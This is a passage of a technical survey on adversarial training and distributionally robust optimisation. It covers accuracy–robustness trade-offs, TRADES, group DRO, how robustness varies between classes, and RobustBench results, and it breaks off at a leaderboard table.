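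4. Because p is at least ½, this is at most p/(1 − p) times the clean error rate.

The argument depends on two disputable premises about the data. The first is that no robust feature predicts the label perfectly. People seem to recognise images accurately despite small perturbations, which suggests that images do contain such features. Tsipras and colleagues reply that people are less accurate than models on some benchmarks, possibly because the models use brittle features that people ignore.

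The other premise is that the adversary can reverse all the weak features at once. At a radius of 0.05 instead of 0.2, the average of the weak features is still right 93.3 per cent of the time under attack, so robustness and accuracy conflict much less.

When both premises hold, standard training produces a classifier that is vulnerable to attack, even with unlimited data. Tsipras and colleagues prove that a standard linear classifier trained with the hinge loss and an ℓ2 penalty relies mainly on the weak features and has less than 1 per cent accuracy under attack. This result requires a slightly larger η, of at least 4/√d. Robust training gives the weak features zero weight, so accuracy is p with or without the attack.

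### Normally distributed classes

When each class has a normal distribution, the best robust classifier has a formula. Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues (2020), in *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification*, derive it for two classes with means μ and −μ, variance 1 in every direction, and an ℓ2 attack of radius ε below ‖μ‖₂. If π is the share of examples with label +1, and q = ln((1 − π)/π), the best rules predict +1 under these conditions:

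Standard: x·μ > q/2.

Robust: (1 − ε/‖μ‖₂) x·μ > q/2.

The attack moves every example ε towards the other class, which has the same effect as moving both means ε closer to zero. No other classifier, however complex, has a lower robust error. The proof uses the fact that, among all regions with a given probability under a normal distribution, a half-space gains the least probability when its boundary moves outwards by ε.

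If the classes are equally common, q is zero and the two rules are identical, so robustness costs no accuracy. If one class is rarer, the weaker signal under attack makes the class shares count for more, and the robust rule predicts the rare class less often. Dobriban and colleagues illustrate this with ‖μ‖₂ = 1, π = 0.2 and ε = 0.5. The error rates follow from their formula:

| Rule | Predicts the rare class when x·μ exceeds | Clean error | Error under attack |
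|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.69 | 11.2% | 20.8% |
| Robust | 1.39 | 13.7% | 18.6% |
| Always predict the common class | never | 20% | 20% |

With three classes, the best robust rule can change abruptly as the radius grows. Suppose the classes have means −2, 0 and 2 on a line, variance 1, and shares of 35, 30 and 35 per cent. At a radius of about 0.35, the best robust rule stops predicting the middle class, and the clean error jumps from about 21 to 32 per cent. This happens because defending the middle class requires a wide region, which misclassifies examples from the classes on both sides.

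Equal class sizes do not remove the conflict under every attack. *The Interplay between Distribution Parameters and the Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff in Classification* (2021) contains a formula for the error of any linear classifier under an ℓ∞ attack. For equally common classes with covariance Σ and a classifier that predicts the sign of w·x, it reduces to

error under attack = Φ( −(w·μ − ε‖w‖₁) / √(wᵀΣw) ),

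where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. If all variances are 1, the best w is the mean vector with every entry moved towards zero by ε. Entries smaller than ε become zero, so the robust classifier ignores weak features that the standard one uses.

Unequal variances can cause a conflict between robustness and accuracy even under ℓ2 attacks. Whether the variances are equal separates the two cases of a theorem in Kumano (2026), *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures*. A transformer is a neural network whose attention layers combine information from different parts of its input, and a linear transformer omits the usual nonlinear weighting. In Kumano's setting, the model receives labelled clean examples of a new task and then classifies an input that an adversary may have perturbed. Its parameters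 stay fixed, so it has to infer the task from the examples, which is called in-context learning. Every task has two equally common, normally distributed classes, and the mean vector μ and covariance Σ are the same across tasks up to a random rotation.

Let r be the number of distinct variances among the directions in which the class means differ. Kumano's Theorem E.1 assumes unlimited training tasks and examples, at least r layers, and an ℓ2 radius smaller than ‖μ‖₂. If r = 1, adversarial training leaves the clean error at its lowest possible value. If r is 2 or more, any positive radius raises the clean error by a constant that depends on μ, Σ and the radius, and more data cannot remove this increase.

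The reason is visible in the weights that the two kinds of training lead to, before rotation and up to scaling:

Standard: Σ⁻¹μ. Robust: (Σ + τI)⁻¹μ.

Here τ is zero without an attack and grows with the radius. If the features share a variance v, standard training gives weights μ/v and robust training gives μ/(v + τ), which point in the same direction and give the same predictions. If the features have different variances, adding τ changes their weights by different proportions, which changes the direction. For example, if two features have means of 2 and 0.4 and variances of 1 and 0.04, standard training gives the second feature five times the weight of the first because it varies little within a class. At a radius of 0.4, robust training gives it only 1.25 times the weight, because an attack of fixed size moves the second feature much further relative to its spread than the first.

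The table compares this example with an ℓ∞ example, in which one feature has mean 2, 400 others have mean 0.1, and all variances are 1.

| Data and attack | Standard classifier, clean / attacked accuracy | Robust classifier, clean / attacked accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 strong and 400 weak features, ℓ∞ radius 0.1 | 99.8% / 91.0% | 97.7% / 97.1% |
| 2 features with unequal variances, ℓ2 radius 0.4 | 99.8% / 91.7% | 99.2% / 96.4% |

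In both examples, giving up a little clean accuracy raises robust accuracy by several points. The severe conflict between the two in Tsipras and colleagues' example arises only when the attack is strong enough to reverse most of the signal.

### Whether image classes are far enough apart

Normal distributions overlap, so even the best classifier makes some errors. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, argue that image classes do not overlap in this way and that the trade-off is therefore not inherent in image classification. Their argument runs as follows:

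1. In four image datasets, images with different labels are far apart. On CIFAR-10, the smallest ℓ∞ distance between two such training images is 0.212, compared with a usual attack radius of 0.031. Across the datasets, the smallest distance is between 3 and 36 times the usual radius, leaving aside a handful of duplicate or very noisy images.
2. Suppose that any two classes are at least 2r apart. An image that moves by less than r is then still closer to its own class than to any other, so a classifier that picks the nearest class is always right.
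3. A perfectly accurate and robust classifier therefore exists for such data.

The first step only measures samples, but the second is a theorem about the whole distribution. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this difference, but argue that close pairs must at least be rare, since none appear in the test sets, and that high accuracy and robustness on those test sets should be possible.

In high dimensions, however, samples can be far apart even when the classes overlap. If we draw 10,000 examples from the distribution with 900 weak features, the closest pair with opposite labels will almost certainly be more than 3 apart in the ℓ∞ norm, 15 times the attack radius of 0.2. This sample passes the separation test by a wider margin than CIFAR-10, yet no classifier for the distribution can be both very accurate and robust. Random variation across the 900 features keeps individual examples far apart,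 even though the class means differ by only 0.2 on each weak feature.

Yang and colleagues also object that the bound of Tsipras and colleagues requires a radius of at least 2η, while usual attack radii are much smaller than the separation between images. This does not settle the matter either, because 2η is the distance between class means on one weak feature, which the separation between individual images does not measure.

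Yang and colleagues' measurements rule out a simpler explanation for the trade-off, which is that the datasets contain many nearly identical images with different labels. The researchers also trained proof-of-concept networks with high accuracy and robustness on some of the datasets, to show that networks can represent such classifiers. This does not show that training can find one that also works on new images.

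### Trade-off curves in linear regression

Regression allows an exact calculation of how much clean loss each improvement in robust loss requires. Javanmard and colleagues minimise a weighted sum of the two:

λ × (clean loss) + (robust loss).

Changing λ traces the best possible trade-off curve, on which lowering either loss raises the other. With independent normal inputs of equal variance and an ℓ2 attack, every solution on the curve is a shrunken copy of the true coefficients. In the running example, with an attack radius of 0.5, these are some of its points:

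| Coefficient θ | Clean loss | Robust loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (standard) | 1.000 | 3.596 |
| 1.75 | 1.063 | 3.267 |
| 1.6 | 1.160 | 3.175 |
| 1.459 (robust) | 1.293 | 3.148 |

Shrinking the coefficient to 1.75 gives almost three quarters of the possible reduction in robust loss, with about a fifth of the increase in clean loss that the full reduction requires. The last part of the reduction raises clean loss the most per unit of robust loss removed, because the robust loss is flat near its minimum while the clean loss rises ever more steeply. Dohmatob and Scetbon's formula gives the robust loss for other attack norms. Under an ℓ∞ attack with normal data, the best curve follows the lasso path.

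This curve assumes unlimited data. Javanmard and colleagues also calculate curves for models trained on n examples with d inputs, in the limit where n and d grow at a fixed ratio n/d. These curves approach the best possible curve as n/d increases. Simulations with 1,000 inputs closely matched the calculations.

When there are fewer examples (n) than inputs (d), a small or moderate training radius lowers the clean loss on new data. The improvement is greatest when n/d is just below 1. With ten examples per input, the clean loss barely changes at first, then rises rapidly as the radius increases.

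A simplified calculation explains the difference. Suppose the signal and the noise contribute equally to the variance of y, and measure losses in units of the noise variance. Fitting by least squares adds about 1/(n/d − 1) to the clean loss on new data, because the estimated coefficients are imprecise. Multiplying them by a factor s changes this excess loss to

(1 − s)² + s²/(n/d − 1).

The first term is the signal lost through shrinkage, and the second is the remaining estimation error. With two examples per input, halving the coefficients cuts the excess loss from 1 to 0.5. With ten, the best factor is 0.9, which cuts the loss only from 0.111 to 0.1, and any factor below 0.8 raises it above 0.111. Robust training in a finite sample similarly gives up some signal to reduce estimation error, though it does not shrink every coefficient equally.

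The training radius also affects which model sizes have the highest clean loss on new data. In standard least squares, this loss peaks when the number of inputs equals the number of examples, where the model can only just fit every example. Javanmard and colleagues find that a larger radius moves the peak to models with more inputs per example.

Tsipras and colleagues found a similar effect of data size in neural networks. With few training images, adversarial training improved clean accuracy, especially on MNIST, but with more images it gave lower clean accuracy than standard training. On the full MNIST dataset, adversarial training with an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 still gave 99.41 per cent clean accuracy, compared with 99.31 per cent for the standard network, while a radius of 2.5 lowered it to 97.79 per cent. On CIFAR-10, every radius they tested lowered clean accuracy.

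Robust prediction can require more examples than accurate clean prediction, even when robust training does not lower clean accuracy with unlimited data. Kumano proves this for a linear transformer when the distance between the classes grows like √d and the attack cancels all but a fixed part of that distance. The transformer then needs only one labelled example to come within a fixed margin of the lowest clean error, but about √d examples to come equally close to the lowest robust error.

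For example, let d = 10,000, ‖μ‖₂ = 100 and all variances be 1, with an ℓ2 attack of radius 98. A classifier that uses a single labelled example as its estimate of μ is off by about 45 degrees. It is almost perfect on clean data but fails completely under attack. Averaging 100 examples reduces the angle to about 6 degrees and raises accuracy under attack to 93 per cent, compared with a maximum of 98 per cent.

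### How correct extra data can do harm

Adding perturbed inputs to the training data can raise the error on clean inputs, even when the added inputs are correctly labelled, if the training set does not determine the model. Javanmard and colleagues discuss work by Raghunathan and colleagues, who attribute the conflict between accuracy and robustness in some cases to a shortage of samples and suggest using unlabelled data to remedy it.

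A noise-free regression with three inputs shows how this can happen. Let y = x₁ + x₂, so the third input is irrelevant, and let the inputs be independent with mean zero and variances of 1, 1 and 9. The only training example is (1, 0, 0), with output 1. Gradient descent from zero finds the weights with the smallest ℓ2 norm that fit this example, which are also (1, 0, 0). Because the weight on x₂ is zero, the average squared error on new data is 1.

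We now add a perturbed copy of the example, (1.1, −0.1, 0.1). Its correct output is also 1, so the label is still right. The smallest solution that fits both examples is (1, 0.5, −0.5). This is closer to the true coefficients, (1, 1, 0), but its error on new data is 2.5. The new weight on the third input has little effect on predictions at the two training points, but it causes large errors on new data, where that input varies widely.

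Unlabelled inputs would reveal this variation. The remedy is to label them with the standard model's predictions, then choose the solution that changes those predictions least while still fitting the two labelled examples. With many unlabelled inputs, the result is (1, 0.9, −0.1), which has an error of only 0.1.

In a noise-free linear model, this procedure can never raise the clean error. The solutions that fit the labelled examples form a flat set that contains the true coefficients. If we define the distance between two solutions as the average squared difference between their predictions, a solution's clean error is its distance to the true coefficients. By Pythagoras' theorem, moving from the standard solution to the nearest point in the set cannot increase this distance.

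Raghunathan and colleagues developed this idea into a method called robust self-training. Yang and colleagues tested the method on image networks and found that it did not close the gap to standard accuracy. However, they used only labelled images to keep the comparison with other methods fair, so they did not test whether unlabelled data would help.

### Where trained networks lose accuracy

Yang and colleagues found that an adversarially trained network can fit both clean and perturbed training images well and still be less accurate than a standard network on test images. On CIFAR-10, with an ℓ∞ radius of 0.031, their adversarially trained network classified 99.84 per cent of clean training images correctly but only 83.51 per cent of clean test images, compared with 93.81 per cent of test images for the standard network. Under attack, the adversarially trained network's accuracy was about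 93 per cent on training images and 43.51 per cent on test images. If it had lost accuracy because it could not fit clean and perturbed images together, its training accuracy would probably have been low too.

The loss of accuracy therefore appears almost entirely on new images. This fits the explanation that robust training needs more data or better regularisation. An inherent trade-off is still possible, because a flexible network can memorise its training images even if no classifier does well on the whole distribution.

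To test the role of regularisation, Yang and colleagues added dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. On SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, dropout raised the adversarially trained network's clean accuracy from 91.68 to 93.05 per cent and its robust accuracy from 54.17 to 57.90 per cent. Since dropout improved both, a trade-off between accuracy and robustness cannot fully explain the original shortfall. Dropout had a weaker effect on CIFAR-10, where clean accuracy rose to 85.20 per cent, still far below the standard network's, and robust accuracy fell slightly.

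### Weighing the two losses with TRADES

Adversarial training minimises only the robust loss, so the user cannot choose how much clean accuracy to give up at a given radius. Including clean images in every batch is a simple remedy. When Tsipras and colleagues trained on half clean and half attacked CIFAR-10 images, with an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, clean accuracy rose from 79.57 to 84.72 per cent, but robust accuracy fell from 41.93 to 37.56 per cent.

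TRADES is a training method that sets the balance with a weight β. Write f(x) for the probabilities that the network assigns to the classes. TRADES minimises the average of

ℓ(θ; x, y) + β · max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of D( f(x), f(x + δ) ),

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The first term is the clean loss. The second is large when a small perturbation can change the prediction a lot, whether or not the prediction is correct. It is the counterpart of the boundary error in linear classification.

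Suppose a two-class network gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 on a clean image and 0.6 after the worst perturbation. With the logistic loss, the clean loss is 0.105 and the divergence between the two predictions is 0.226. The TRADES loss is 0.33 with β = 1 and 1.46 with β = 6, while the adversarial training loss is 0.51. Only the clean loss uses the label, so the divergence term can also use unlabelled images.

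In linear regression, the corresponding objective is the squared error plus β times the largest squared change in the prediction. That change is ε²‖θ‖*², so under ℓ2 attacks the method is ridge regression with weight βε². In the running example, it gives θ = 2/(1 + βε²). At a radius of 0.5, increasing β from 0 to about 1.5 moves the solution along the full curve of best trade-offs, from the standard coefficient of 2 to the robust one of 1.459. Increasing β further shrinks the coefficient below 1.459 and raises both losses.

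Yang and colleagues found a similar effect in a small network trained on MNIST. Raising β from 3 to 6 lowered its clean accuracy from 98.96 to 97.54 per cent and its robust accuracy from 96.66 to 93.68 per cent. A larger network kept its clean accuracy and became slightly more robust.

On CIFAR-10, TRADES with β = 3 had higher clean accuracy than adversarial training (85.55 per cent against 83.51) and higher robust accuracy (46.63 per cent against 43.51). Part of the accuracy lost in adversarial training is therefore due to the method. The TRADES network was still about eight percentage points less accurate on clean images than the standard network, and these experiments cannot show how much of that gap a better method or more data would remove.

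## How losses are redistributed among examples

Two models can have the same average loss even if one makes moderate errors on every example and the other is nearly perfect on most examples but badly wrong on a few. The loss profile, the distribution of losses over individual examples or groups, captures this difference. Robust training changes both the average and the profile, and whether the profile becomes more or less even depends on what the adversary is allowed to change.

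### Changing the weights instead of the inputs

An adversary can leave every data point where it is and change how much each one counts. Give example i a weight wᵢ, where the weights are non-negative and average 1. Standard training sets every weight to 1. Robust training by reweighting minimises

max over allowed w of (1/n) Σ wᵢℓᵢ(θ),

where ℓᵢ(θ) is the loss on example i. The worst weights favour the examples with the highest losses, and the constraint on w limits how far they can do so. Three constraints are common:

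- An f-divergence ball limits the average of f(wᵢ), where f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. Choosing f(w) = w ln w gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and f(w) = ½(w − 1)² gives the chi-squared divergence.
- Conditional value at risk caps every weight at 1/α. The worst-case loss is then the average over the worst fraction α of the examples.
- Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, gives all members of a group the same weight and otherwise leaves the adversary free. The worst-case loss is then the highest average loss of any group.

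Unlike a Wasserstein ball, none of these lets the adversary create an input that is not in the data.

### Average loss plus a multiple of its spread

*Variance-based regularization with convex objectives* (Duchi and Namkoong, 2016) derives a simple formula for the worst case over the chi-squared ball. Let ρ be the radius of the ball, and let m and s be the mean and standard deviation of the losses over the examples.

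1. Write wᵢ = 1 + uᵢ. The uᵢ average zero, and the average of uᵢ² is at most 2ρ.
2. The weighted loss is m plus the average of uᵢ(ℓᵢ − m).
3. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, that average is at most √(2ρ) s.
4. The adversary reaches this limit with uᵢ = √(2ρ)(ℓᵢ − m)/s, provided that no weight becomes negative.

The worst-case loss is therefore

m + √(2ρ) s.

If some weights would become negative, this expression is only an upper bound. For losses that span a range M, it is too high by at most 2Mρ.

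Duchi and Namkoong penalise the spread because the average loss on new data can exceed the training average by an amount that grows with √(variance/n). A model with a slightly higher training loss but much less spread may therefore be safer. Penalising the standard deviation directly is difficult because it is generally not convex in θ, even when the loss is. The worst-case weighted loss is convex whenever the loss is, because it is a maximum of convex functions. Duchi and Namkoong let ρ shrink in proportion to 1/n, and found in experiments that the method improved predictions for rare classes but made those for common classes slightly worse.

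Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2017), in *Calibration of Distributionally Robust Empirical Optimization Models*, study a version without a fixed radius, in which the adversary pays a penalty of 1/δ times the divergence. (Their paper is about maximising rewards; the results below are restated for losses.) If f″(1) = 1, the worst case for small δ is approximately m + ½δs², and the minimiser moves by

θ(δ) − θ(0) ≈ −δ H⁻¹ Cov(∇θℓ, ℓ).

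This has the same form as the adversarial influence function, with a covariance in place of Φ. The covariance measures how the parameter gradient differs between examples with high and low losses. Henry Lam derived a closely related expansion while studying how far an expected value can move if a simulation model is slightly wrong.

As in adversarial training, the small shift in θ raises the average loss only in proportion to δ². It lowers the variance of the losses in proportion to δ, because the standard minimiser does not usually minimise that variance. On new data, the average loss also changes by an amount of order δ/n, which can be positive or negative, so a little reweighting sometimes lowers the average loss as well.

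In a logistic regression on breast cancer data, Gotoh and colleagues estimated by resampling that δ = 0.2 would improve the average log-likelihood by 1.1 per cent and cut its variance by about 33 per cent. When they chose a portfolio of ten assets from 50 months of returns, δ = 3 cut the variance of the investor's utility by 42 per cent and lowered its average by 0.07 per cent. Choosing δ to maximise average utility would have given δ = 0 for the portfolio, with no reduction in variance. They recommend plotting the estimated mean against the variance and choosing δ from the curve.

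### One dataset, two adversaries

Suppose we fit a single constant θ to the numbers 0, 0, 0, 0 and 10 with squared loss. Standard training gives the mean, 2. The average loss is 16 and the standard deviation of the losses is 24.

For θ between 0 and 5, the average loss is 16 + (θ − 2)² and the standard deviation of the losses is 40 − 8θ. With a chi-squared ball, the robust minimiser is 2 + 4√(2ρ) until it reaches 5. At ρ = 0.02 and θ = 2, the adversary gives each zero a weight of 0.9 and the 10 a weight of 1.4. The robust minimiser for this ρ is 2.8. Moving θ from 2 to 2.8 raises the average loss by only 0.64 but lowers the standard deviation by 6.4.

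A different adversary keeps the weights equal but may move each number by up to 1. It moves the observed values because the model has no input. The worst loss on a number y is then (|y − θ| + 1)², and the average of these losses is smallest at θ = 1.4.

| What training minimises | θ | Loss on each 0 | Loss on the 10 | Average loss | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 2 | 4 | 64 | 16 | 24 |
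| Worst case in a chi-squared ball, ρ = 0.02 | 2.8 | 7.8 | 51.8 | 16.6 | 17.6 |
| Average of the worst three losses | 3.33 | 11.1 | 44.4 | 17.8 | 13.3 |
| Worst single loss | 5 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 0 |
| Average loss after each number moves by up to 1 | 1.4 | 2.0 | 74.0 | 16.4 | 28.8 |

Reweighting the examples shifts θ towards the point at 10 and makes the losses more even, while moving the points has the opposite effect on both.

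This happens because the adversaries differ in how they change the pull each example exerts on θ, which for squared loss is proportional to the example's residual. At θ = 2, the four zeros each pull down by 2 and the 10 pulls up by 8, so the pulls balance. Reweighting multiplies the pull of the example with the largest loss. Moving the points adds 1 to every pull, so the zeros pull down by 12 in total and the 10 pulls up by 9. With a limit of ε on each movement, the objective is the mean squared error plus 2ε times the mean absolute error, plus a constant. The mean absolute error is lowest at the median, so increasing ε moves θ towards the median, 0, which it reaches when ε is 3.33.

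If the adversary's budget limited the points' movement only on average, as in an order-2 Wasserstein ball, θ would stay at 2. The adversary would then move each point in proportion to its residual, which would increase every point's gradient by the same factor.

Worst-case reweighting of examples and attacks on inputs do not always move the parameters in opposite directions. In the regression y = 2x + noise, the residuals are normal for every coefficient, so changing the coefficient only scales the distribution of losses. Any worst-case reweighted loss is then a fixed multiple of the average loss, and the best coefficient stays at 2. Training against input attacks of radius 0.5 lowers the coefficient to 1.459 and raises the expected clean loss at input x from 1 to 1 + 0.29x². The expected loss barely changes near x = 0 but more than doubles at x = 2.

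### Why reweighting may not change a classifier

Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, prove that f-divergence reweighting gains nothing when the loss is the error rate itself. Every example then has a loss of 0 or 1, and the adversary can do no better than to move weight from the correct examples to the misclassified ones. How much it gains depends only on how many misclassified examples there are. With the chi-squared ball, a classifier with error rate e has a worst-case error rate of

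e + √(2ρe(1 − e)),

until this reaches 1. At ρ = 0.02, an error rate of 5 per cent becomes 9.4 per cent and one of 10 per cent becomes 16 per cent. Since the order of the classifiers never changes below a worst-case error of 1, the classifier with the lowest ordinary error also has the lowest worst-case error.

Training uses a smooth surrogate such as the logistic loss, and reweighting the examples can change which parameters minimise it. Hu and colleagues show that for a model with a single real-valued output, any stationary point of the reweighted problem is also a stationary point of standard training with a steeper loss, which penalises large errors more heavily. In regression, where the training loss is also the loss that matters in use, the steeper loss can protect against a shift in the data. It also makes the model more sensitive to outliers, such as the 10 in the five-number example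 if it is a recording error. They argue that in classification the steeper loss brings the same sensitivity without a matching benefit, because it is still a surrogate for the error rate on the original distribution.

This negative result depends on the adversary being free to reweight any example. Hu and colleagues therefore propose restricting the adversary with assumptions about the structure of the shift. One such restriction is to let it reweight only whole groups of examples. Suppose a classifier is wrong on 1 per cent of a group that makes up nine tenths of the data, and on 41 per cent of the rest. Its average error is 5 per cent. Another classifier, wrong on 8 per cent of each group, has a higher average error but a much lower worst-group error, so standard training and group DRO would rank the two differently.

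### Networks that fit every training example

Large networks pose another problem for group DRO. If a network reaches zero loss on every training example, every weighted average of the losses is also zero, so the adversary cannot raise the loss by reweighting the groups.

Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, tested this on three datasets in which an irrelevant attribute usually predicts the label:

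- Waterbirds combines photographs of birds with new backgrounds. Most waterbirds appear over water and most landbirds over land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show waterbirds on land.
- In CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, the label is hair colour and the attribute is gender. The smallest group is blond men, with 1,387 of 162,770 images.
- In MultiNLI, the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Words such as "never" and "nobody" are associated with contradiction. The smallest group contains 1,521 of 206,175 examples, in which the second sentence has such a word but still follows from the first.

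Group DRO raises a group's weight when its loss is high, then updates the parameters using the new weights. It was used to fine-tune standard image and language networks. The table gives test accuracy on the worst group, in per cent, for standard training and then for group DRO.

| Training regime | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual regularisation, trained to convergence | 60.0 / 76.9 | 41.1 / 41.1 | 65.7 / 66.4 |
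| Strong ℓ2 penalty | 21.3 / 84.6 | 37.8 / 86.7 | – |
| Early stopping | 6.7 / 86.0 | 25.0 / 88.3 | 66.0 / 77.7 |
| Best settings for each method | 63.7 / 91.4 | 47.8 / 88.9 | 66.4 / 77.7 |

With the usual regularisation, standard training and group DRO both classified at least 99 per cent of the worst group's training examples correctly, so the poor test results come from a failure to generalise. The two methods performed similarly on CelebA and MultiNLI, but group DRO was already 17 points ahead on Waterbirds, although Sagawa and colleagues describe the methods as performing alike with this level of regularisation.

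A strong ℓ2 penalty prevents the network from fitting every example, so the training objective determines which ones it gets wrong. On Waterbirds, standard training fitted the smallest group poorly, with a worst-group training accuracy of 35.7 per cent, compared with 97.5 per cent for group DRO. The penalty also lowered the worst-group accuracy of standard training, so the middle rows exaggerate the advantage of group DRO. The last row gives a fairer comparison, in which group DRO gained between 11 and 41 points on the worst group and lost between 1.4 and 3.5 points of average accuracy. On MultiNLI, a stronger penalty did not help, and the gain came from early stopping.

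A simpler method gives each group a fixed weight inversely proportional to its size. With the best settings, its accuracy on the worst group was 88.0 per cent in Waterbirds and 83.3 per cent in CelebA, but only 64.8 per cent in MultiNLI, slightly below standard training. For convex losses, some set of fixed weights always reproduces the robust solution. In the five-number example, θ = 5 is the weighted mean if the 10 gets half the total weight. For neural networks, such weights may not exist, and finding them when they do is as hard as solving the robust problem.

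### Reweighting and implicit bias

Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022) explain in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* why reweighted networks can end up so close to networks trained with ERM, the standard method. Their analysis covers any method that trains on a weighted average of the losses, even if the weights change at every step.

In linear regression, every gradient descent update is a linear combination of the training inputs, and the example weights only change the proportions. If the inputs are linearly independent, training from a given starting point can reach only one θ that fits every example. Training that brings the loss to zero therefore ends at that θ, whatever the weights. In a small test with five images of the digit 0 and one of the digit 1, standard training, fixed weights and group DRO all converged to the same parameters.

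This argument does not apply to attacks on the inputs, because they change the vectors that the updates add together. In the earlier regression with a single example, training against ℓ∞ attacks reaches (2.5, 0), whereas gradient descent on the original input reaches (2, 1) whatever weight that input gets.

Zhai and colleagues prove similar results for other models. Reweighted linear classifiers converge to the direction with the largest ℓ2 margin if the example weights converge to positive values. For networks trained on squared error, the difference between the predictions of reweighted and standard training goes to zero as the width grows. Adding an ℓ2 penalty changes the predictions little unless it noticeably raises the training loss. If the average training loss still falls below τ, the predictions differ from those of unpenalised standard training by at most order √τ. This agrees with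 Sagawa and colleagues' finding that only strong penalties helped.

The theorems assume a linear or extremely wide model and very long training, so they do not apply when training stops early. Zhai and colleagues accept that early stopping helps on some easier tasks, but they cite two broad comparisons on realistic data in which reweighting methods did not significantly improve on standard training even with early stopping. Other remedies change parts of training that the example weights cannot. Adding data changes the training inputs, and pretraining changes the starting point. Adjusting the classifier's outputs can give small groups larger margins. Replacing the logistic loss with one that falls more slowly at large margins makes the final direction of a linear classifier depend on the example weights again.

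### Which classes pay for adversarial training

Adversarial training of a deep network rarely brings the loss under attack to zero on new images, and the remaining loss is spread unevenly across classes. In *To be Robust or to be Fair*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2020) measured this on CIFAR-10, which has equally many images of each class, using an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255. The table gives test error rates in per cent for two of the hardest and two of the easiest classes.

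| Class | Clean error, standard training | Clean error, adversarial training | Error under attack, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 11.3 | 34.8 | 82.7 |
| Dog | 10.0 | 26.9 | 66.4 |
| Car | 1.8 | 6.1 | 34.3 |
| Ship | 3.5 | 6.4 | 40.8 |

The standard network's error under attack was 100 per cent on all four classes. Adversarial training therefore helped cars far more than cats, and it added 23.5 points to the clean error for cats and 4.3 points for cars. In relative terms, however, the clean error roughly tripled for both classes. The wider gap in clean error between them could simply result from the network becoming less accurate overall.

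Xu and colleagues raise this possibility and answer it with a model in which average accuracy barely changes. Two equally common classes have normal distributions with means of opposite sign, and one class is harder because its variance is larger. The attack again acts like moving the means closer together, which here shifts the best linear boundary towards the harder class. Their illustration has two features, means of (2, 2) and (−2, −2), variances of 2 and 1, and an attack radius of 0.5. Replacing the best standard linear rule with the best robust one raises the clean error of the harder class from 1.12 to 1.48 per cent and lowers that of the easier class from 0.76 to 0.50 per cent. The average rises only from 0.94 to 0.99 per cent, but the gap between the classes more than doubles. Adversarial training can therefore favour easy classes without a general loss of accuracy, though the model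 does not show how much of the gap on CIFAR-10 has this cause.

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness* (2020) found differences between classes across many datasets, architectures and training schedules, and adversarial training seemed to widen them. The paper attributes these differences partly to classes sharing features, as cats and dogs do.

### Evening out the classes

Xu and colleagues try to reduce the gap by measuring each class's error on held-out images during training. When a class's error is well above average, they either increase its weight in the loss or train it with a larger perturbation radius. Using held-out errors avoids the problem of training losses that have already vanished. The table gives their CIFAR-10 error rates in per cent.

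| Method | Clean error, average / worst class | Error under attack, average / worst class |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 15.5 / 33.8 | 56.4 / 82.7 |
| Extra weight on the class with the highest robust error | 19.2 / 28.3 | 58.2 / 80.1 |
| Adjusted weights | 16.0 / 22.5 | 57.6 / 73.3 |
| Adjusted radii | 16.9 / 24.9 | 51.9 / 75.5 |
| Adjusted weights and radii | 17.0 / 26.8 | 52.7 / 69.5 |

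Reweighting has a limited effect on the boundary error. When Xu and colleagues gave extra weight to the boundary error of the deer class, that error fell, but the clean error for deer rose. Using a larger radius for the class reduced its boundary error without raising its clean error.

Making errors more even across classes sometimes worsens overall performance, but not always. On CIFAR-10, the combined method raised the average clean error by 1.5 points. On SVHN, it lowered both the average clean error, from 9.4 to 7.7 per cent, and the worst class's error under attack, from 73.7 to 64.0 per cent. The reweighting in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness* reduced overall accuracy or robustness.

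More recent work treats the problem as unsolved. *GF-Score* (2026), which proposes a way to measure the disparity without running attacks, cites gaps of over 30 percentage points in robust accuracy between classes. It also lists newer remedies, including a 2024 method that applies distributionally robust optimisation to the classes within adversarial training. This method combines the two lines of research by having one adversary perturb the inputs while another chooses the class weights.

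*Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation* (2025) uses two measures of how robust accuracy varies across classes. The first is robust accuracy in the worst class, or in the worst tenth of classes when there are many classes with few test images each. The second is the standard deviation of robust accuracy across classes divided by its average. In one test, a network trained with an earlier method had an average robust accuracy of 23.8 per cent but only 1.6 per cent in its worst classes, with a ratio of 0.81. The ratio can improve when the average rises, even if the gaps between classes stay the same, so it should be reported alongside worst-class accuracy.

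## Measured changes in deep networks

The formulas for small perturbations describe a short step away from the standard minimiser, but deep networks are usually trained against perturbations large enough to defeat a standard network completely. The effects of training at this scale have to be measured by experiment. On CIFAR-10, the usual ℓ∞ radius is 8/255, which lets the adversary change each colour value, a number from 0 to 255, by up to 8. According to RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust image classifiers, an attack of this size cuts a standard network's accuracy from 94.78 per cent to zero.

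### The strongest image classifiers

RobustBench tests every entry with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, and records a lower accuracy when someone finds a stronger attack. In April 2026, a WideResNet-94-16, a residual network with 94 layers and 16 times the basic width, ranked first on CIFAR-10. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) reported the same ranking in June. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) lists the top model on ImageNet. The table gives accuracies in per cent.

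| Dataset and ℓ∞ radius | Model | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | WideResNet-94-16 | 93.68 | 73.71 |
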